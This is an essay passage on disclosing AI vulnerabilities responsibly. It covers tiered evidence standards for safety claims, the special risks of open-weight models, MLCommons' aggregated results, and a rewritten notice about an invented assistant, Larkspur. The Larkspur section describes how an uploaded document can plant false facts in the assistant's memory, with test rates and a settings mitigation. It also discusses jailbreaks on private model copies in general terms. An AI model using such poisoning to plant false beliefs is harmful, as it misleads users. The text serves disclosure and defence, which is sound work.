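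*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If the evidence is safe to release, the researchers publish it and the paper can make ordinary claims. If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence, and the paper can make strong but qualified claims. If nobody outside can examine it, the paper can mention the result as context but can't rely on it to show that a model is safe enough to release.

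Their proposal addresses claims that a model is *safe*, but the same rule is fair to vendors when a finder claims that one is unsafe. A finder who lets nobody check the evidence should write "we observed this in our tests" and avoid general verdicts about the product. It is better to give the full method to a trusted reviewer and name that reviewer in the publication. The finder can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short fingerprint that lets others check later that the file has not changed.

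Describing only the general pattern of a vulnerability can still reveal too much. PentesterLab (2026) describes how researchers mentioned a vulnerability in Fastjson, a software library, before releasing the technical details, and the mention alone led other people to investigate. Staying silent until the patch is out, the usual remedy, doesn't work when the vendor refuses to change anything. In that case, the finder has to decide at the outset whether to keep the method private permanently.

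### Open-weight models

An open-weight model needs separate treatment because its developer can't patch or recall the copies already in use. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, nobody can impose the solution centrally.

When a model can be downloaded, publication is more valuable for flaws that harm a deployer's own users, such as sycophancy or prompt injection. Nobody knows everyone who has downloaded the model, so a private report to the developer reaches few of the people who can act. The notice should identify the exact release and warn that models built from it, often under other names, may behave the same way. Deployers can then add filters, limit what the model may do or choose another model.

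Publication is more dangerous when the person running the model is the attacker. Someone seeking help with a weapon can run a private copy with no filters, so other deployers' precautions won't stop them. A published jailbreak would keep working on that copy indefinitely. The jailbreak may add little if the attacker could already retrain the model to stop refusing, but retraining takes more skill than copying a prompt. The method should therefore stay private permanently.

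Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. MLCommons tested eight open-weight models and gave the developers 14 days' notice. It published an overall grade for each model, but combined the results for particular hazards across all eight. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects to publish nothing more detailed in future.

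The combined results don't tell a deployer which of the eight models is worst at, say, protecting privacy. MLCommons withheld that detail partly because its automatic judge made too many errors to support reliable margins of error for each model. It plans to publish more once it can measure those margins. Child-safety experts had advised that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, so withholding results has a drawback even on the most sensitive subjects.

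### Rewriting an overclaiming notice

The following notice concerns an invented assistant, Larkspur, which by design remembers facts from documents that its users upload.

> CRITICAL ZERO-DAY: hackers can brainwash your AI with one document! All 40 million Larkspur users are compromised. Larkspur knows and REFUSES to fix it. Try it yourself with the attached file, then uninstall.

A fair version could read:

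> By default, Larkspur 4.2's assistant saves facts from documents that users upload and draws on them in later conversations, so someone who persuades a user to upload a document can plant a false statement. In September 2026 we tested 50 documents on our own accounts. The assistant saved the false statement from 41 of them (82 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 69 to 90) and later repeated 12 of the 41 as fact. We know of nobody who has been harmed, and we have not tested other versions. You can switch off "Learn from documents" in the settings. With it off, the assistant saved nothing in 50 further tests. You also need to delete any false memories it has already saved. We reported this to Larkspur on 14 September, and it replied on 21 September: "This feature works as intended. Users can review and delete memories at any time." Larkspur explains the feature on a help page but not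 on the upload screen, and we think it should do both. On 1 October we told the company that we would publish on 8 October. We have given Larkspur our test documents and will share them with researchers who want to check the results. One of us advises a competing company.

The new title replaces "zero-day", which normally means a vulnerability the vendor has had no time to fix. Larkspur has known about this one for weeks, and the feature is intentional. "Brainwash" also suggests control over the whole assistant, but the tests showed only that the assistant stored false statements and sometimes repeated them.

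The publication should give the software version, the default setting, and separate rates for how often the assistant saves a statement and how often it later uses it, because a saved statement does no harm until the assistant uses it. It should also say that the finders know of no victim. It should not say that 40 million users "are compromised", because that figure counts everyone who has the feature, not everyone who has been attacked.

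Advising users to uninstall is excessive when changing one setting may be enough. The finders tested that setting and saw no failures in 50 attempts, but that can't exclude a failure rate of a few per cent, so they report the count and don't promise complete protection. They also mention old memories, because a user who only changed the setting might wrongly feel safe.

The phrase "REFUSES to fix it" leaves out Larkspur's reason. The company's reply shows that users have some control, which readers can weigh against the missing explanation on the upload screen. The dates show that Larkspur had a chance to respond, and the finders now ask for a specific change that would leave the feature in place.

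Removing the attached file mainly protects curious readers, who would otherwise have planted its false statement in their own assistants. It doesn't keep much from attackers, since anyone could write such a document. The last sentence discloses an interest that might have made the finders exaggerate, so that readers can take it into account.
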